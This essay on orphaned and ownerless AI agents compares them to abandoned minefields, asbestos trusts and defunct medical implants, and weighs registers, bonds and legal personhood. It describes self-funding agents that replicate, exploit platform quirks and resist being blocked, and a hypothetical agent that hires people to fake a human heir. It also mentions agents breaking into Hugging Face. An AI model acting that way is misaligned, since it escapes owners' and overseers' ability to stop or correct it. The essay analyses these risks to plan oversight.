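An orphaned agent may have nobody left to order its shutdown. Minefields posed this problem long before software did. The soldiers who laid the mines go home, and the army or even the country they fought for may cease to exist.

### Who has to clear a minefield

Mines are much easier to clear with a map. Under Article 9 of Amended Protocol II, forces that lay mines must record each minefield's position, the number and types of mines, and the date they were laid. When the fighting ends, they must give the other side and the United Nations the records for areas they have left. But while either side still has troops on the other's territory, both may withhold the records for security reasons, so an occupation can delay the handover for years.

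Three treaties divide up the clearance itself.

| Treaty | Weapons covered | Who must clear | What a force that has left owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, Article 10 | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | Whoever controls the land | Technical and material help, if the party in control allows it |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Anti-personnel mines | The state with jurisdiction or control, within ten years | Nothing beyond the general duty of members to help if they can |
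| Protocol V | Unexploded and abandoned shells, bombs and other munitions, but not mines | Whoever controls the land | Help "where feasible" |

ICBL-CMC notes that the ten-year clearance deadline covers every mined area under a member's jurisdiction or control, whoever laid the mines, although extensions are common. If an invader mines a valley in a member state and withdraws, that state therefore has to clear it.

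States adopted Protocol V in 2003. *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008), a guide from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, explains that the protocol's clearance duties apply only to munitions left behind after it took effect for the state concerned. This excludes many older munitions. Clearance teams in Belarus sometimes still find munitions from the Napoleonic Wars.

It makes practical sense for whoever controls the land to clear the mines, because nobody else can send in teams safely. But that isn't a reason to make the same government pay. The treaties could have made the force that laid the mines pay. Instead, they provide only for it to help, with qualifications that make helping easy to avoid.

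Records also go out of date. GICHD describes quick surface searches in Kosovo that left dangerous areas unmarked and with ambiguous official records, in some cases for many years. Local people tend to assume that land is safe once a team has visited. In Bosnia in 2014, floods and landslides moved mines and carried off warning signs, so a farmer following an accurate map from the 1990s could still walk into a mined area.

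### What clearance costs, and who pays

Teams cleared about 163 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), which summarises a yearly survey by the research group Mine Action Review. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the cleared area. Both totals fell from 2024, when teams cleared 175 square kilometres and destroyed 131,190 mines, according to MAG's *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025).

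Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, has now cleared every area that it knew or suspected to be mined. It spent more than €1.2 billion and destroyed over 63,000 mines, according to *Božinović* (Grandov, 2026), an article in the newspaper Jutarnji list. That is roughly €19,000 per mine, while a simple anti-personnel mine costs a few dollars to make. Most of the money is spent on searching, so a field with three mines can cost as much to clear as one with three hundred. Croatia will also continue to support the victims.

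The world spent $1.07 billion on clearance and related work in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Affected countries paid $306 million of this, about 29%, and donors paid $761 million. Only about 5% of the donors' money went to helping victims. From 2020 to 2024, affected countries paid about a fifth of the total, according to ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026).

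Some donors are paying to clear weapons they used themselves. The United States bombed Cambodia and Laos heavily during the Vietnam War, and is now among the largest donors to clearance. But its funding is voluntary, and in 2025 it froze funding across the whole sector. UN News (2025) lists Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe as places where programmes had shut down. American support to Cambodia has since restarted. Donors also prefer to fund clearance in current wars over old ones. Ukraine received a third of all international funding in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or none.

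### Have mine manufacturers ever paid?

No court appears ever to have ordered a mine manufacturer to pay for clearance or for a victim's injuries. A mine that blows off a farmer's foot has worked as designed, so it is hard to call defective. Many manufacturers were state factories, which usually cannot be sued in foreign courts, and fragments of an old mine may not show who sold it to whom. In the United States, a company that built a weapon to the government's own specifications has a strong defence.

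The nearest precedent is Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. Its manufacturers paid $180 million in 1984 to settle claims by American veterans, without admitting fault. American courts later rejected a similar claim by Vietnamese victims.

A government could instead charge weapons manufacturers a levy, which would not require anyone to prove a defect or trace a fragment. But it would raise money only from companies that still exist, in countries willing to tax them, and many old mines were made by defunct companies in countries unwilling to impose a levy. A levy is more promising for AI agents because most of their developers still exist.

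### Bankrupt manufacturers and their successors

A company that buys another company's factory and inventory does not usually take on the seller's liabilities. Exceptions include cases where the buyer agrees to take them on or is really the old company under a new name. California added another in Ray v. Alad (1977). A man fell from a defective ladder several months after its manufacturer had sold its business and begun to dissolve. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name, with the same staff and equipment. The state's supreme court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had left the injured man with nobody else to sue and the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation.

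Most American states have not followed California. The fear is that buyers will avoid any company with dangerous old products, so it will close and its customers will lose their repairs. That would be a serious loss to hospitals using a bankrupt developer's purchasing agent. Still, a buyer that takes over the running agents can correct them, so it has less excuse than the ladder company had.

Bankruptcy can also wipe out claims. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, before it had recalled the cars with faulty ignition switches, and a new company bought most of the business under a court order meant to free it from old claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let that order bar the ignition-switch claims, because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and had not properly notified the owners that they could lose their claims.

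### The asbestos trusts

Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so when Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it owed money to people who were not yet ill. Its solution became a model that Congress wrote into law in 1994. The company puts money and shares into a trust, and in return it can stay in business. The court bars asbestos lawsuits against the company and sends present and future claims to the trust. A representative appointed by the court argues for the future victims.

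The difficulty is guessing how many people will claim. Suppose a trust has $100 million and expects 4,000 claims worth $250,000 each. The claims add up to $1 billion, so it can pay 10% of each. After paying 2,000 people $25,000 each, it discovers that there will be 8,000 claims in all. The other 6,000 people have to share the remaining $50 million, or about 3.3% of what their claims are worth.

The Manville trust began by paying asbestos claims in full, ran short of cash within about two years, and by 2001 was paying 5% of their value. By the end of 2010, all the American asbestos trusts together had paid about $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, an average of around $5,300 each. That is a small sum for a fatal cancer, though many of the claims were for milder conditions. Without the trusts, later victims might have received nothing.

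A trust also depends on the company being worth keeping in business. Johns-Manville had factories and future profits to contribute, but an AI start-up that rents its computers and owes money to its investors may leave little for anyone.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

Some products harm people when support for them ends. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by a retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer the patient wore, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and outlines, and some could make out a doorway or a kerb. The system cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and more than 350 people received Second Sight's implants.

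Second Sight stopped making its eye implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it was close to insolvency. Patients who broke the glasses or computer used with the implant had to ask doctors and other patients for spare parts. One man told reporters that when he needed a brain scan, he could not get the company's advice on whether an MRI was safe with the implant. Second Sight merged with another medical company in 2022. Patients still had the implants in their eyes, and removing one requires another operation.

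A duty to repair does little good if the company has no money or engineers. Regulators could have required Second Sight to deposit parts and technical documents with an independent body before the first operation, when the company still had investors. This would have raised the price of an already expensive device, but a stock of spare glasses is a small expense given that a patient who agrees to permanent surgery relies on the company for life.

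A hospital is in a milder version of the same position when the developer of its AI agent goes bankrupt. The agent may stop overnight if the developer hosts it, but if the hospital runs it, the agent keeps placing orders and nobody is left at the developer to repair it.

### How organisations lose track of agents

The hospital's agent was orphaned when its administrator left. Closing an employee's accounts normally ends that person's access, but an agent with its own login keeps running. Companies have a good reason to give agents separate logins, because an agent that shares the employee's login would stop when the account closed, perhaps in the middle of an order. Separate logins are probably also how many agents become orphaned.

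An agent can lose its owner in a reorganisation even if nobody leaves. If a hospital splits its purchasing department in two, each half may think the other is watching the agent. Managers who cancel a project end its meetings and budget, but may not know about a scheduled job that costs a few cents a day. Sometimes the person who set up the agent still works there but has forgotten it.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes through a program it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Its new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old program, and engineers failed to install the new software on one of the eight servers. On that server, the switch turned on the old program, which sent out orders for shares without stopping. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but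 nobody acted on them. The reused switch is very like the reused glove code, and the emails are like those a developer might send to the administrator who has gone.

Nobody seems to have independently counted orphaned AI agents. Companies that sell login-management tools publish surveys on the subject, often with alarming percentages, but these are marketing figures. The results depend on who chose to answer and what each person meant by an agent, and staff are unlikely to count agents they have forgotten.

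An organisation can make a better estimate from its own records with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the hospital finds 60 agents in its bills and 50 in its login records, with 30 in both. The login records include half of the agents found in the bills. If they also include half of all the agents, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 80 different agents, so about 20 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. A cheap agent that seldom logs in will probably be missing from both, so the true number is likely to be higher.

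### Agents that pay for themselves

An orphaned agent in a hospital still runs on the hospital's money, but some agents have money of their own. They keep it on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together, so no bank can close the account. Any person or program that holds the secret key to a blockchain wallet controls the money in it.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe how such an agent pays for the model, computing and storage it needs by trading, selling analysis or launching tokens (digital coins that people buy hoping the price will rise). A sealed area of a processor can generate the key and hide it even from the person who set up the agent. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anybody can revive it decades later by sending it more.

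Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" when it keeps running after its owner has died, lost the keys or drifted away. Most of their paper is openly fiction, including a technical standard, dated February 2035, for inheriting agents, but it starts from a real system. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. They summarise an earlier study, which found that some agents survived and others died out under market pressure, that agents exploited quirks of the platform, and that their descendants diverged in behaviour.

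Spore.fun shows that software can hold money, pay its own bills and make new versions of itself. It is weaker evidence that agents can support themselves for years, because token income depends on people continuing to speculate on the tokens.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
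|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work with tools while a sponsor pays | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the computer or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other computers | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its own methods when people block it | No single organisation |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income at least covers the cost of its model, tools, computing, payments and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that could run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would clear about $32 a week before any other costs, and a small fall in advertising rates could leave it unable to cover them.

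Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for all four levels already exist, but admit there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. As one reason for doubt, they cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, but Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Their other reasons still hold. The index does not measure whether an agent makes a profit, small mistakes build up over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own methods may make them worse.

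An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional makes a much more confident prediction, that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Its author claims to have met people, some of them wealthy, who plan to release swarms of these agents. The author also points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face never copied their own model elsewhere, so somebody could still have switched off the computers they ran on. Experimental self-funding agents already exist, but an agent that nobody can stop is still a prediction. That possibility is worth planning for, since such an agent could not be recalled once released.

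### Identifiers and registers

Each agent could carry a permanent number linked to a responsible person, much as a car carries a licence plate. Hyperdimensional would also number agents that have no owner, so that businesses could refuse to deal with any that commit crimes and the authorities could freeze their money. It opposes banning ownerless agents outright because a ban would push even harmless ones into crime.

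A police officer can see that a car has no plate, but an agent without a number can pose as a human customer. Websites could catch it only by checking humans too. According to the essay, people would therefore need identifiers. Ideally, they could prove they are human without revealing who they are, which would protect anonymous speech, but by the essay's own account nobody is close to building such a system.

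A register works better for ownerless agents inside organisations, because nobody is hiding them. But it could have gone on listing the hospital's administrator as an agent's owner long after the administrator left. Each entry should therefore expire unless it is renewed, and suppliers should reject agents whose entries have expired. Without those two rules, a register could mislead people as badly as a minefield map drawn before a flood moved the mines.

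### A named owner and a successor

The fictional standard in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a set time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, a community vote chooses a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

Hu and Fangting then identify three ways people or agents could abuse their own design. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent. An heir who would automatically inherit a valuable agent has a motive to murder its owner. An agent could also hire people to pass the identity checks for it, creating a false human heir that it controls. This heir would meet every requirement on paper, but a court would find no real person behind the name. Stricter checks help for a while, but they also make a convincing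 false identity more valuable.

A simpler option is for a hospital to name a post, such as head of purchasing, as an agent's owner instead of a person, because the post remains when its holder leaves. But a successor might inherit forty agents on the first day and read about none of them. The hospital could check whether the arrangement works in practice by asking the successor to switch one of the agents off and on again.

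### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A developer could pay for future injuries in advance. Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of injuring someone in a year, an injury costs $1 million, and agents run for ten years. The expected cost is $1,000 per agent. A single $1,000 bond would not cover a $1 million claim, so the bonds have to be pooled. A pool for 10,000 agents would hold $10 million, enough to cover the ten injuries expected over the ten years.

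But agents that share a model can fail together. If one bad update injured 200 people, their claims would come to $200 million and the pool could pay only 5% of that, the same share as the Manville trust.

Oil wells suggest that bonds also tend to be too small from the start. From 1960 until 2024, an American company could cover a lease on federal land with a $10,000 bond, although plugging a single well can cost more than that. Companies went bankrupt and left wells leaking, and in 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells. Companies lobby against large bonds at the start of a project, when nobody can yet point to a victim. But large bonds would keep small AI developers out of the market, which is a drawback if they build safer agents than the big companies do.

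Ordinary insurance has a different weakness, because a policy lapses when its owner stops paying. To deal with this, British motor insurers have since 1946 run a shared fund that pays people injured by uninsured drivers, and now also those injured by drivers nobody can trace. Insurers pass the cost on to their policyholders. A similar fund for AI agents would be unfair to careful developers, who would pay for careless ones, but leaving an injured patient with the whole loss is worse.

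### Seizing the agent's money

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares ownerless agents to ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. If an agent has operating funds, a court could likewise seize them to compensate the victim, which might also stop the agent.

A ship is valuable and must eventually enter a port. An agent that barely covers its costs may hold only a few hundred dollars, and if its key is sealed inside a processor, no official can order anyone to hand the key over. Courts would have to act through the businesses the agent deals with. Hu and Fangting expect companies that issue digital currencies to freeze the agent's coins, and other services to refuse its requests. Those measures could stop the agent from paying its bills until somebody sent it money in another form, but they would seldom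 raise enough to compensate someone for a serious injury.

### Making the agent a legal person

Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes giving some agents a selection of these rights and duties, chosen for a practical purpose. An ownerless agent could then be sued and penalized, so a victim would always have at least a nominal defendant. The agent wouldn't need to have a vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious.

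A developer could abuse this by setting up each risky agent as a separate legal person with $500 in its wallet, then telling the injured patient to sue the agent. Courts sometimes hold owners liable when a company was created only to avoid debts, and could do the same here, but the patient would first have to win that argument. Lawmakers could limit personhood to agents whose owners nobody can identify, but that would reward owners who hide well.

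Making an agent a legal person also seems unnecessary for this purpose. Courts can already seize property without finding its owner, and California's rule against blaming the AI works because the law treats the people behind it as the defendants. A penalty has little point unless it changes someone's behavior, and an agent may not respond to the threat of losing money the way a company's directors do.

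The paper's other example is New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 because of its importance to the local Māori people. Human guardians act on the river's behalf. An orphaned agent would also need a human representative, at least to pay its debts and switch it off, so a court would still have to find a person willing to take charge of it.
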